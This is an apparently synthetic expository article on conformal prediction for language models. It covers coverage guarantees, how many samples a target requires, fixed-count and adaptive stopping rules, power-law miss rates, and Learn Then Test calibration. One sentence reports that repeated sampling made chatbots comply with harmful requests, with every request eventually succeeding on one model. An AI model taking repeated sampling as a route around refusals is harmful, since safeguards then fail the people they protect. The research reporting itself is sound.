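# Sampling a language model until a coverage target is met: conformal methods and their computational cost

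## Coverage guarantees and why text must be sampled

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of candidate answers that contains a correct one with a probability the user picks beforehand. Statisticians developed it for problems where the answer is a single number or one of a short list of labels. More recently, researchers have adapted it to large language models, which write text by repeatedly choosing the next word or word fragment at random according to learned probabilities. Because of that randomness, the same prompt can yield a wrong answer on one attempt and a right one on the next. A user who wants at least one right answer can keep sampling, but it is hard to know when to stop. Too few attempts miss the target, and each additional attempt requires another run of the model.

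A draw is one complete answer sampled from the model, which takes one model call. The prediction set is the set of candidates a method returns for a prompt. Coverage is the share of prompts whose prediction set contains at least one acceptable answer. Alpha is the miss rate the user will tolerate, so alpha = 0.1 means a target of 90% coverage.

### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, sets the threshold using a calibration set of n examples with known answers that the model never saw in training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the method step by step, with an image classifier as the running example.

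1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the input badly. For a classifier, one minus the probability it assigns to the label will do.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort these scores and take the one at rank ceil((n+1)(1 - alpha)), where "ceil" means rounding up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new input, score every possible answer and keep each one whose score is no higher than the threshold.

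Suppose there are nine calibration photographs of animals, alpha is 0.2, and the correct labels score 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.40, 0.55, 0.72 and 0.90. The rank is ceil(10 × 0.8) = 8, so the threshold is 0.72. For a tenth photograph, the classifier assigns probability 0.50 to fox, 0.30 to dog, 0.15 to cat and 0.05 to wolf. The scores are then 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95, so the prediction set is fox and dog. Lowering alpha to 0.1 raises the rank to 9 and the threshold to 0.90, which adds cat to the set. At alpha = 0.05 the rank would be 10, but there are only nine scores. The convention, as given in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), is to set the threshold to infinity, which admits every label. A finite threshold for a 95% target requires at least nineteen calibration examples.

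The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, because it comes from counting ranks. The still-unknown score of the tenth photograph's correct label can be ranked together with the other nine scores. If the ten examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would leave their joint distribution unchanged, then the new score is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks, ties aside. The prediction set contains the correct label exactly when the new score is among the eight smallest, which has probability 8/10. In general the probability is ceil((n+1)(1 - alpha))/(n+1), which is never below 1 - alpha and, without ties, exceeds it by at most 1/(n+1). The "+1" is there because the new example is ranked too.

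Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the example of items picked without replacement from a finite list: each pick affects the next, yet every order is equally likely. A poor model makes the resulting label sets less useful. If the scores were random noise, the recipe would return a random set of labels that was large enough to meet the coverage target but useless.

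### From listing answers to sampling them

Step 4 is difficult for text because it requires a score for every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^94 strings of twenty fragments. Even infinitely many candidates can be manageable, as with real numbers, where the prediction set is usually an interval described by its two endpoints. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* that sets of text have no such compact description. Nobody can list all the strings below a score threshold, and the model may provide only one sample at a time, not its full distribution.

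Step 2 also has a problem, because a prompt rarely has only one correct answer. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sorting algorithms. Many different programs solve the same task, so the samples may include a program as good as the reference program but never the reference program itself.

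Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, deal with both problems by calibrating the sampling procedure. The prediction set consists of answers the model produced, and a yes-or-no test decides whether each answer is good enough to count as "admissible". For trivia questions, their test was an exact match with a reference answer after removing articles, capitals and punctuation. For chest X-ray reports, they ran a separate labelling model on both the generated report and a radiologist's report, and required all 14 labels to agree. For code, Shahrokhi and colleagues give the example of a program that passes every test case. Coverage then means that at least one answer in the set is admissible. Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024), in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, observe that ordinary coverage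 is the special case in which the test requires an answer identical to the reference.

Kladny and colleagues also restate coverage in a form that lets the counting argument apply again. If a method keeps every draw, then after j draws the set contains an admissible answer exactly when the first admissible one arrived at draw j or earlier. The unknown quantity is therefore the number of draws needed, which is a whole number and easy to list. A calibration prompt that needed seven draws can be ranked among the others, just as a photograph with a score of 0.72 was.

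Unlike listing, sampling can miss an answer, and *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) notes that an answer missing from the samples cannot be covered. According to *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026), several earlier methods assumed this would not happen.

### When the test is a poor proxy

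The guarantee concerns answers that pass the test, which may not be good answers. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) objects to the whole approach because such tests may accept incomplete or misleading answers. In medicine, Kladny and colleagues similarly doubt automatic checks based on word overlap or machine learning, and conclude that human experts have to do the checking during calibration.

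If a method reaches 90% coverage on a test that is too lenient, and for 15% of prompts the only answers the test accepted were wrong, then real coverage is 75%. No amount of extra calibration data would reveal this, because the calibration data contain the same error.

Quach and colleagues prove that the coverage guarantee still holds for the true standard when calibration uses a conservative test, one that may reject good answers but never accepts an answer the true standard would reject. Any answer that passes the test also meets the true standard. So if the sets for at most 10% of prompts lack an answer that passes the test, at most 10% lack one that meets the standard. However, the test rejects some good early draws, so calibration overestimates how many draws are necessary.

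Few practical tests err only towards strictness, as a word-for-word match with a correct reference does. Unit tests tend to be lenient, since a program can pass them all and still contain a bug. For news summaries, Quach and colleagues accepted any output whose word-overlap score against a human summary reached 0.35. Such a threshold can err both ways, rejecting a good paraphrase or accepting a summary that copies the right words but gets a fact backwards. The result about strict tests doesn't apply there, so a coverage figure should be read as coverage according to the test used.

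The test for admissibility runs on calibration prompts, for which a reference answer or an expert is available. A new prompt often has neither, so even if the test is perfect, the user receives a set that probably contains an admissible answer and must work out which one it is.

### Two guarantees, and what neither covers

The counting argument gives a marginal guarantee, meaning that coverage is at least 1 - alpha when averaged over both the random choice of calibration examples and the random new prompt. But a developer typically calibrates once and uses the result for every later prompt, so an unlucky calibration set can leave coverage low for all of them.

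With only nine photographs, coverage can vary widely between calibration sets. If examples are independent and scores have no ties, the long-run coverage from a calibration set follows a known distribution, which is Beta(8, 2) in the animal example. Its mean is the 80% target, but about 44% of such calibration sets would give coverage below 80%, and about 7% below 60%. The spread shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration examples. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend roughly 1,000, at which point a 90% target typically produces coverage between 88% and 92%.

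The high-probability guarantee limits the risk of an unlucky calibration set by requiring coverage of at least 1 - alpha for all but a fraction delta of calibration sets. Quach and colleagues use a procedure called Learn Then Test to achieve this guarantee with delta = 0.05. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that split conformal prediction can also achieve it if run at a slightly smaller alpha. For 1,000 examples, a 90% target and delta = 0.05, that means using the score at about rank 916 instead of rank 901, or an alpha of roughly 0.085. The high-probability guarantee also requires the data to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), not merely exchangeable. Comparing methods at the same nominal alpha is unfair to the one with the stricter guarantee, so Shahrokhi and colleagues adjusted alpha when they compared their marginal method with that of Quach and colleagues.

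Neither guarantee applies to an individual prompt. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. If prediction sets always cover the truth for A and never for B, coverage is exactly 90%, but the sets are useless to anyone in B. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* reports a milder case, in which a standard method calibrated jointly on questions about inventions and landmarks met its overall target but did not closely meet it in each category. For sampled text, coverage is likely to fall short on hard prompts, which are often the ones where users most want a guarantee.

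Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can usefully guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input when inputs vary continuously and the method assumes nothing about the data. Any method with that guarantee must include any given answer, however absurd, with probability at least 90%, which is no better than returning every possible answer 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. Guaranteeing coverage for a few groups fixed in advance is feasible. For example, a developer could calibrate separately on medical and legal questions, but each group would need its own calibration set.

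### The calculation if p were known

How many draws does a coverage target require? The simplest case assumes that each draw for a prompt is admissible with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that k draws all fail is (1 - p)^k. To keep that at or below alpha, take logarithms and divide by log(1 - p), which is negative and therefore flips the inequality:

k ≥ log(alpha) / log(1 - p), so the smallest sufficient number is ceil(log(alpha) / log(1 - p)).

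For p = 0.2 and alpha = 0.1 the ratio is 10.3, so 11 draws are needed. Ten draws would leave a 10.7% chance of failure, and 11 leave 8.6%. The number of draws rises quickly as p falls. At the same alpha, 4 draws are enough when p is 0.5, but 45 are needed when p is 0.05 and 230 when p is 0.01.

Quach and colleagues present this formula as a toy example and call the assumption that p is known unrealistic. The value of p depends on the prompt, and estimating it for a new prompt would require checking answers, which a user usually can't do. Using the average p from calibration prompts can greatly overstate coverage. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives each problem i its own success probability p_i, so the chance of at least one success in k draws is the average of 1 - (1 - p_i)^k across problems. This can be far lower than the value the formula gives for the average p. Suppose half of all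 prompts have p = 0.39 and half have p = 0.01. The mean is 0.2, for which the formula gives 11 draws to reach 90% coverage. With 11 draws, the easy half almost always succeeds but the hard half fails about 90% of the time, so overall coverage is about 55%. Reaching 90% with the same number of draws for every prompt would take 161 draws each, nearly all of them unnecessary for the easy prompts.

Recent models show this kind of spread. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows for AI agents, reports results from eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, an Opus model never passed on 8 tasks, passed every time on 6, and had mixed results on the other 11. A Gemini model never passed on 6 tasks and had mixed results on the other 19. Eight failures don't show that p is zero, because eight straight failures happen about two times in three even when p = 0.05.

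The benefit of additional draws also differs between models. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning for data-analysis agents, ran three models ten times each on 45 tasks. On the yes-or-no tasks, GPT-6 Astra's success barely depended on repetition, which suggests that p was close to 0 or 1 for most of them. For GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B, the chance of at least one success rose towards Astra's level within about five attempts.

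Draws from the model give some information about how hard the prompt is. Shahrokhi and colleagues treat draws as independent given the prompt, while Quach and colleagues write that draws are not independent. Both statements are consistent with i.i.d. sampling from the model. With p fixed, one failure has no effect on the next draw, but to an observer who doesn't know p, each failure is evidence that the prompt is hard. Without a test, the observer can't see failures directly, but can see the text of the draws, whether they agree with each other, and sometimes the probabilities the model assigned to them. Adaptive methods try to estimate a prompt's difficulty from clues like these or from the prompt alone.

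### Why the number of draws can depend on the draws

A stopping rule that depends on the data can inflate the error rate. For example, a scientist who keeps recruiting subjects until a result looks significant will report too many false findings. Conformal methods avoid this problem because they treat each prompt, together with all its draws and the decision to stop, as a single example.

We can think of each prompt as having its own admissibility test and an endless sequence of the draws the model would produce for it. A stopping rule fixed in advance may halt after 2 draws for one prompt and 19 for another, but it produces a single result per prompt, such as a score or a hit or miss. If the prompts with their sequences are exchangeable, applying the same rule to each gives exchangeable results, so the ranking argument still holds. Quach and colleagues use the same reasoning in the i.i.d.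 setting. They sample separately for each prompt, so the hits and misses are themselves i.i.d., however many draws each one took. The procedure can also involve randomness, and Kladny and colleagues explicitly allow random scores.

What the argument does require is that the whole procedure run identically on calibration prompts and new ones. Calibration may set the threshold, but the developer has to settle the rest beforehand or choose it on separate data. Angelopoulos and colleagues include an exercise on this trap, in which someone calibrates two models and then keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration set. That innocent-looking choice is enough to void the guarantee. So is a user who stops early because an answer looks convincing, if nobody did the same during calibration. (Drawing more than the rule requires is safe for coverage as long as the set keeps everything, because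 an extra answer can't remove an admissible one.)

Changes after calibration also break the guarantee. If a provider updates the model, or a developer changes the temperature, which controls how random the draws are, p may change for every prompt. Eleven draws succeed 91% of the time at p = 0.2, but only 69% of the time if p drops to 0.1. A change in the mix of prompts can also lower coverage, even if the model stays the same. In the example with easy and hard halves, 161 draws gave 90% coverage; if hard prompts grow from 50% to 80% of traffic, coverage falls to about 84%. Quach and colleagues also exclude multi-turn conversations, where each prompt depends on the last. They suggest that reweighting the calibration data could handle some shifts in the mix of prompts, though they didn't test it. Otherwise, restoring the guarantee requires a new calibration set, with new draws and admissibility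 checks.

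## Drawing the same number of answers for every prompt

The simplest way to reach a coverage target with sampled text is to draw the same number of answers, K, for every prompt and discard the least trustworthy. The developer chooses K in advance, and calibration sets only the threshold for keeping an answer.

### Draw, group, score and filter

Most fixed-count methods for question answering work roughly like this:

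1. Draw K answers for each of n calibration prompts.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer given twice.
3. Give each group a score that is low when many draws agree on the answer or when it resembles the other draws.
4. For each calibration prompt, record the score of an admissible answer. The threshold is the score at rank ceil((n+1)(1 - alpha)), as in split conformal prediction.
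5. For a new prompt, draw K answers, group and score them in the same way, and return those that score no higher than the threshold.

Suppose K is 10 and the score is one minus the share of draws in the group. A model asked for the capital of Australia answers Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so a threshold of 0.75 keeps Canberra and Sydney. Step 5 needs no reference answer, because the scores depend only on the draws.

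In *API Is Enough*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) designed such a method for commercial models whose providers return text but not its probabilities. The frequency of each answer across repeated draws could estimate its probability, but they calculate that an estimate within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, can take 9,604 draws. Conformal prediction only needs scores that rank the answers sensibly, so they use a few dozen draws. However, so few draws produce ties. Ten draws allow only ten possible frequencies, and a threshold at a tied value must keep all the tied answers or none of them.

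Their score therefore adds two terms to the frequency. One is the entropy of the draws, which is higher when the model gives many different answers to the prompt, and the other is the answer's similarity to the most frequent answer. They choose the weights using separate validation data. On trivia questions with 20 draws and alpha = 0.2, adding the two terms reduced the average set size from almost 6.5 answers to 4.27.

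A few months later, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) published a similar method in *ConU*. Each answer's score is one minus the mean of its frequency and its average similarity to all the groups, with each group weighted by its own frequency. They drew ten answers per question from seven models, on four datasets. At alpha = 0.1, reported coverage ranged from 90.2% to 100%. The average set held 1.03 answers for the best combination of model and dataset (LLaMA-3-70B on trivia) and 4.28 for the worst (LLaMA-2-7B on medical exam questions).

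Agreement among draws is a useful signal only where the model's most common answers tend to be right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 draws from a small Llama model on each of 500 competition mathematics problems. At least one draw was correct for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%. The second figure hardly changed after about 64 draws, since further sampling only makes it clearer which answer the model gives most often. On problems like these, a prediction set has to keep less common answers to get close to 88% coverage.

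### When no draw is admissible

Step 4 has a gap. For some calibration prompts none of the K draws is admissible, so there is no score to record.

Wang and colleagues require at least one admissible draw for every calibration prompt and assume the same of every new prompt. They argue that if none of n calibration prompts failed, exchangeability limits the chance of failure on a new prompt to 1/(n+1). This is correct if no calibration prompts failed in the first place. But if a developer removes the prompts that failed, the remaining ones are no longer exchangeable with new prompts, which still include some that fail. The guarantee then applies only to prompts for which sampling succeeds. If sampling fails for 20% of prompts and coverage is 90% among the rest, overall coverage is 72%.

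The reported results are easiest to understand in this restricted sense. On the medical exam questions, LLaMA-2-7B's most likely answer was correct 38% of the time, yet sets built from ten draws had 100% coverage. Wang and colleagues say they have yet to address how to check whether a correct answer has been sampled, and *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* calls it unrealistic to assume that one has.

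Su and colleagues keep the failed prompts and give them an infinite score, which ranks them last. With 99 calibration prompts and alpha set to 0.2, the threshold is the 80th smallest score. If 15 prompts fail, 84 scores are finite, so the threshold is finite too. If 25 fail, only 74 scores are finite, so the threshold is infinite and the filter keeps every draw. Even then, about a quarter of new prompts will have no admissible answer among their draws. The formal guarantee holds only if an infinite threshold is taken to mean "the answer could be anything", which is a form of abstention that counts as covering the truth but gives the user no information.

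Su and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing targets that each model could reach. The strictest alpha they report for Llama-2-13B is 0.2 on one set of trivia questions and 0.35 on WebQuestions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. For the weaker Vicuna-7B on WebQuestions, it is 0.575, a target of 42.5% coverage.

### The coverage ceiling

The share of prompts for which K draws include an admissible answer is a ceiling on coverage. Filtering can only remove answers, so no choice of score or threshold can raise coverage above it. (A numerical prediction set can also include values close to a draw, which lets it cover a near miss.)

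*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, from March 2026, gives developers a way to estimate the ceiling before they choose alpha. The paper defines the minimum achievable risk as f/(n+1), where f is the number of calibration prompts with no admissible answer among the K draws. Its main theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 - alpha for any alpha at or above this minimum.

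The threshold rule starts with a strict threshold and loosens it until

(misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ alpha,

where a miss is a calibration prompt whose filtered set contains no admissible answer. The "+1" allows for the worst case, in which the new prompt is a miss too. Loosening the threshold can never bring the number of misses below f, because even a filter that keeps everything can't cover those prompts. The rule therefore has a solution only if alpha is at least (f + 1)/(n + 1), which is slightly more than the stated minimum.

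With 2,000 calibration prompts and 200 failures, for example, the stated minimum alpha is 200/2,001, or 0.09995, but the rule requires 201/2,001, or 0.10045. Setting alpha = 0.1 therefore meets the theorem's condition, but no threshold satisfies the rule. The difference is always 1/(n+1), so it hardly matters with 2,000 prompts. But with 19 prompts and no failures, the stated minimum is zero, which would mean perfect coverage, while the rule requires an alpha of at least 0.05. Using infinite scores gives the same corrected boundary. In the example with 99 prompts, 15 failures give 16/100, which is below 0.2, and 25 failures give 26/100, which is above it.

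The experiments used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and six question-answering datasets, with 4,000 questions from each and K = 20. Results were averages over 100 random splits into calibration and test halves. Coverage typically fell short of the target when alpha was below the minimum risk, and met or exceeded it when alpha was above. Changing the score altered the size of the sets much more than their coverage, as the theory predicts. A stricter test of admissibility raised the minimum risk. Larger values of K lowered it, but each increase helped less than the last.

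### Predicting which prompts are out of reach

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* calls the same ceiling "matchability" and measures it. The method, CAELUM, has the model restate each question in five ways and draws ten answers to each version, for 50 draws per question. It then groups the answers, and matchability is the share of questions whose reference answer matches one of the groups.

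The main test ran three recent open models, of 4 to 9 billion parameters, on six datasets with a coverage target of 90%. Only two of the 18 combinations reached the target. In 16 of the 18, coverage equalled matchability to three decimal places, because so many calibration questions had failed that the calibrated threshold excluded no groups. Qwen3-8B covered 81% of trivia questions, while Gemma-4-E4B covered 21% of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Larger models helped only a little, with matchability over all six datasets rising from 61% with Qwen3-8B to 66% with Qwen3-32B.

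Some of these failures are predictable from the question alone, before any sampling. CAELUM uses a simple classifier (logistic regression on a numerical representation of the question and some surface features) to pick out questions that the model can probably answer, and then calibrates on that group only. Some of the picks will be wrong. Let rho be the share of the group for which no draw matches the reference. Coverage within the group then satisfies

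1 - alpha - rho ≤ coverage ≤ 1 - rho.

The upper bound is the ceiling again. The lower bound accounts for lenient thresholds. Calibration ensures that at least 1 - alpha of the group have scores within the threshold, but when the threshold admits every score, these include unmatched questions, which are not covered and make up at most rho of the group. With alpha = 0.1 and rho = 0.2, coverage lies between 70% and 80%. If rho exceeds alpha, the target cannot be met even within the group.

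Over 78 evaluations, which also included two larger Qwen models, mean coverage was 0.74 for questions predicted to be answerable and 0.65 for all questions, both well short of 0.9. The gain comes from leaving out harder questions, not from answering any question better. The classifier was fairly weak. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, it ranked them correctly about two times in three. Still, predicting answerability before sampling could save all 50 draws on a question the model can't answer.

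A separate detector, applied after the 50 draws, flagged the sets for 46% of questions as possibly missing the answer. About 57% of those flags were right, so a system that withheld every flagged set would withhold many sets that contain the answer.

### What a mixed population costs

How large must K be? Suppose a model is good at 60% of the prompts it receives, with p = 0.7, mediocre at 30%, with p = 0.2, and poor at the remaining 10%, with p = 0.02. If the prediction set keeps every draw, the miss rate after K draws is

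0.6 × 0.3^K + 0.3 × 0.8^K + 0.1 × 0.98^K.

The smallest K that meets each target is as follows.

| Coverage target | K | Coverage at p = 0.2 | Coverage at p = 0.02 | Model calls per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 93% | 22% | 12,000 |
| 95% | 35 | over 99.9% | 51% | 35,000 |
| 99% | 114 | over 99.9% | 90% | 114,000 |

Putting the average p, 0.482, into the formula for a single known p gives 4 draws for a 90% target, but 4 draws would cover only 78% of these prompts. By K = 12, the easy prompts are almost certain to be covered, and the hardest tenth of prompts accounts for 79% of the misses. Raising K further mainly helps that tenth, but a fixed count adds the same number of draws to every prompt. At K = 114, the easy prompts use 68,400 of the 114,000 calls, although they need only 1.4 draws on average to yield a first admissible answer. Adaptive methods try to avoid the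 excess calls.

These figures apply to a developer who knows the three values of p. A developer who has to calibrate needs a larger K, to leave some margin. With 1,000 calibration prompts and alpha = 0.1, the corrected boundary allows at most 99 failures. At K = 12 the expected number of failures is 99.1, so only about half of all calibration sets would allow a finite threshold. At K = 15 about 95% would.

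Filtering also uses part of the 10% error allowance, because it can discard good answers. At K = 12, prompts with no admissible draw use up nearly all of the allowance, so the filter can discard very few good answers. At K = 35, only 5% of prompts have no admissible draw, so the filter can be stricter. More draws can therefore lead to smaller prediction sets. Su and colleagues saw this tendency as they raised the number of draws from 10 to 40, although at alpha = 0.2 their sets were worse with 15 draws than with 10.

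### The last few per cent

In the three-group example, no prompt has p below 0.02, so the miss rate eventually halves with every 34 additional draws. A real workload probably has no such lower limit. Some of its hard prompts are very hard, and a few are even harder.

A Beta(a, b) distribution is a convenient model of such a spread. Its density is proportional to p^(a-1) × (1-p)^(b-1), and a smaller a puts more prompts near p = 0. To get the miss rate, average the chance of K straight failures over this distribution:

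miss rate = E[(1 - p)^K] = B(a, b + K) / B(a, b).

Here B is the beta function, the constant that makes the density integrate to one. The factor (1 - p)^K merely raises the exponent of (1 - p) in the density, which is why the integral has the same form with b + K in place of b. In terms of the gamma function, the result is

miss rate = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + K) / Γ(a + b + K)].

For large K the second ratio approaches K^(-a), so the miss rate falls as a power law, a constant times K^(-a), instead of shrinking by a constant factor with each draw. Bay and Yearick derive this result and show that halving the miss rate takes 2^(1/a) times as many draws, or four times as many when a = 1/2.

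If b is also 1/2, the miss rate is close to 1/√(πK). Coverage of 90% takes 32 draws, 95% takes 128, and 99% takes 3,183. The average p in this population is 0.5, almost the same as in the three-group population, but 99% coverage takes 28 times as many draws. Average accuracy is therefore a very poor guide to the number of draws needed for high coverage.

The exponent depends only on the hardest prompts. After K draws, most of the prompts still without an admissible answer have p below roughly 1/K, and the share of prompts with p that low shrinks as K^(-a). *More Bang for the Buck* shows that any density that behaves like c × p^(a-1) near zero gives a miss rate of about c × Γ(a) × K^(-a). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) also proves the converse: under mild conditions, if the miss rate follows a power law at large K, the density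 must have this form near zero.

### Do language models follow a power law?

Several language models show power-law behavior over the range of draws that researchers have measured. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) fitted curves in which the logarithm of coverage is a power law in the number of draws. The fits were less exact than those of scaling laws for training, most noticeably on a set of formal mathematics problems. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) fitted the Beta model to several language models and also found power-law decay when the number of draws was large.

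Schaeffer and colleagues tested both the power law and its explanation, using existing records of Pythia models, a family of small open models, attempting 128 competition mathematics problems. The miss rate on each problem fell exponentially, as expected for a fixed p. The average over problems followed a power law, and the estimated values of p clustered near zero, as predicted. Repeated attempts to make chatbots comply with 159 harmful requests gave the same pattern, except on Llama 3 8B. Every request eventually worked on that model, so there was no tail of nearly impossible cases, and the miss rate fell faster than any power law.

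Measured exponents can be well below the 1/2 of the worked example. *More Bang for the Buck* reports 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. At that exponent, halving the miss rate takes 7.7 times as many draws, and going from 90% to 99% coverage takes nearly 900 times as many. In the same experiments, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b solved almost every problem within a few rounds, which left too few unsolved problems to estimate an exponent.

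It is hard to tell from such data whether a power law continues or flattens at a ceiling. If some prompts have p exactly zero, coverage levels off below 100% however many answers a developer draws. But after 10,000 failures, a prompt with p = 0 looks the same as one with p = 0.000001. For two Llama 3 models, Bay and Yearick report coverage at 10,000 draws of 100% (rounded) on grade-school mathematics and 98% on competition problems. The remaining 2% of competition problems could be impossible for these models or just very hard.

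None of these measurements used a current frontier model, and the older exponents may not predict how one behaves. If most prompts have p close to 0 or 1, as the CausalDS results suggested for GPT-6 Astra on yes-or-no tasks, coverage gets close to its practical maximum within one or two draws, and increasing K mostly wastes calls.

Training can also change the highest coverage that K draws can reach. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) studies reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers and warns that single-draw accuracy and coverage at 256 draws can move in opposite directions. An updated model could then be right more often on the first try but leave more prompts with no admissible answer among 256 draws. A coverage target that was feasible before such an update may no longer be feasible with the same K.

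Measuring the coverage curve is safer than assuming an exponent. If a developer makes N draws for a prompt and c of them are admissible, the chance that a random selection of K draws contains at least one admissible draw is 1 - C(N - c, K)/C(N, K), where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from N. Averaging this chance over prompts estimates coverage for every K up to N from a single batch of sampling. The developer should use prompts outside the calibration set.

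## Conformal Language Modeling: a calibrated rule for when to stop

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach et al., released in 2023 and presented at ICLR 2024) replaced the fixed count with a stopping rule. The procedure draws one answer at a time and stops when a score for the collected answers reaches a calibrated threshold, so it may draw one answer for an easy prompt and twenty for a hard one.

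*TorchCP* (2024), a Python library for conformal prediction, includes the method. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) cites recent work that extends the idea beyond sets of answers, to calibrate when a reasoning model should stop thinking or when to reject steps an AI agent has taken.

### The sampling loop

The procedure has three thresholds, which calibration sets together, and a sampling cap M, which the developer chooses. For each prompt it works as follows:

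1. Draw an answer.
2. Discard it if its quality score is below a floor.
3. Discard it if it is too similar to an answer already in the set.
4. Otherwise, add it to the set and compute a confidence score for the whole set.
5. Stop if the confidence score has reached the stopping threshold or if M draws have been used. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Quach and colleagues set M to 20 in all their experiments. They measured similarity by word overlap, and quality by the probability the model assigned to the answer, adjusted for length. The adjustment is needed because every additional word fragment multiplies the probability by a factor below one, so long texts would otherwise always look worse than short ones. For an answer of L fragments with probability P,

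quality = exp(log P / ((5 + L)/6)^0.6).

An answer of one fragment keeps its probability unchanged. For 20 fragments, the formula divides the log-probability by about 2.35.

Suppose the question is which river flows through Baghdad. The quality floor is 0.05, the similarity limit is 0.8, and sampling stops when the qualities of the answers in the set sum to at least 0.65.

| Draw | Answer | Quality | Result | Sum for the set |
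|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Euphrates | 0.30 | Added | 0.30 |
| 2 | Nile | 0.02 | Discarded for low quality | 0.30 |
| 3 | Euphrates | 0.30 | Discarded as a duplicate | 0.30 |
| 4 | Karun | 0.08 | Added | 0.38 |
| 5 | Tigris | 0.41 | Added, and sampling stops | 0.79 |

The user receives Euphrates, Karun and Tigris. The set contains the right answer, but the loop did not check this because a new prompt has no reference answer. The two discarded draws each required a model call. If the question had been the capital of France and the model's first answer had been Paris, with quality 0.95, sampling would have stopped after one draw.

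The second "Euphrates" adds nothing to the sum. The fixed-count methods of Su and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues treat such repetition as evidence for an answer, because they don't have access to the model's probabilities or don't use them. Here the model's probability for an answer already reflects how often it would come up, so counting repeats would count the same evidence twice.

### Four confidence scores

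The confidence score can be any function of the set, as long as it doesn't depend on the calibration data. Quach and colleagues compared four such functions.

FIRST-K is the baseline. It counts draws and discards nothing, so every prompt gets the same number. The only difference from the fixed-count methods of the previous section is that calibration chooses K. FIRST-K+REJECT also counts draws but removes near-duplicates, so the size of the set varies with the prompt while the number of draws essentially does not. (Read literally, the published pseudocode checks the stopping condition only when an answer joins the set. A duplicate at draw K would then delay the stop until the next new answer.)

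MAX is the quality of the best answer in the set, and SUM is the total quality of all the answers, as in the Baghdad example. Only these two adapt the number of draws to the prompt as intended, stopping early when the model assigns high probability to the answers it has sampled.

Weak answers bring the set closer to stopping under SUM, because their scores add up, but not under MAX. If one draw in four exceeds the MAX threshold for some prompt, MAX takes four draws on average, ignoring the cap. However, SUM may continue after a strong answer. If "Tigris" had come first in the example, a MAX rule with a threshold of 0.4 would have stopped at once, while the SUM rule would have continued until "Euphrates" was also drawn.

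Both scores rely on probability as a reasonable guide to correctness, which it may not be for an individual prompt. In one of the paper's news examples, about hormone therapy for prostate cancer, the model's first summary was admissible and had a quality of 0.51, while the second was inadmissible and had a quality of 0.91. The set included both, so it counted as covered. If the order had been reversed, a MAX rule with a threshold of 0.6 would have stopped after one draw and returned only the bad summary. Calibration can raise the threshold until such cases are rare enough, but it can't identify them. With a fixed number of samples, the misses are mostly prompts with a low p. A likelihood-based rule also misses some prompts on which the model was confident and wrong. It stops early on these and returns a small set, which looks reliable to the user.

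MAX and SUM also need a provider that returns probabilities along with the text. If it returns only text, a developer could use FIRST-K or design another score, such as one based on agreement among draws.

### Why one threshold at a time is not enough

Split conformal prediction can calculate a single threshold directly because loosening it can only add answers to the set. When three thresholds interact, however, loosening one can reduce coverage.

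In the Baghdad example, if the developer relaxes the similarity limit so that duplicates can enter the set, the second "Euphrates" raises the sum to 0.60 and "Karun" raises it to 0.68, which is above the stopping threshold. Sampling then ends at the fourth draw, before "Tigris" appears, so the set no longer contains the correct answer.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides a calibration method that doesn't assume there is only one threshold, or that errors rise or fall steadily with a threshold. The method tests each candidate setting, which consists of one value for each of the three thresholds. The null hypothesis is that the setting's true miss rate is above alpha, so rejecting it means accepting the setting as safe.

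To test a setting, the developer runs the sampling loop on n calibration prompts and counts the misses, m. The p-value is

P(Binomial(n, alpha) ≤ m),

which is the chance of seeing m or fewer misses if the true miss rate were exactly alpha. If the true rate were higher, so few misses would be even less likely. A setting passes when its p-value is no greater than delta, the tolerated share of unlucky calibration sets.

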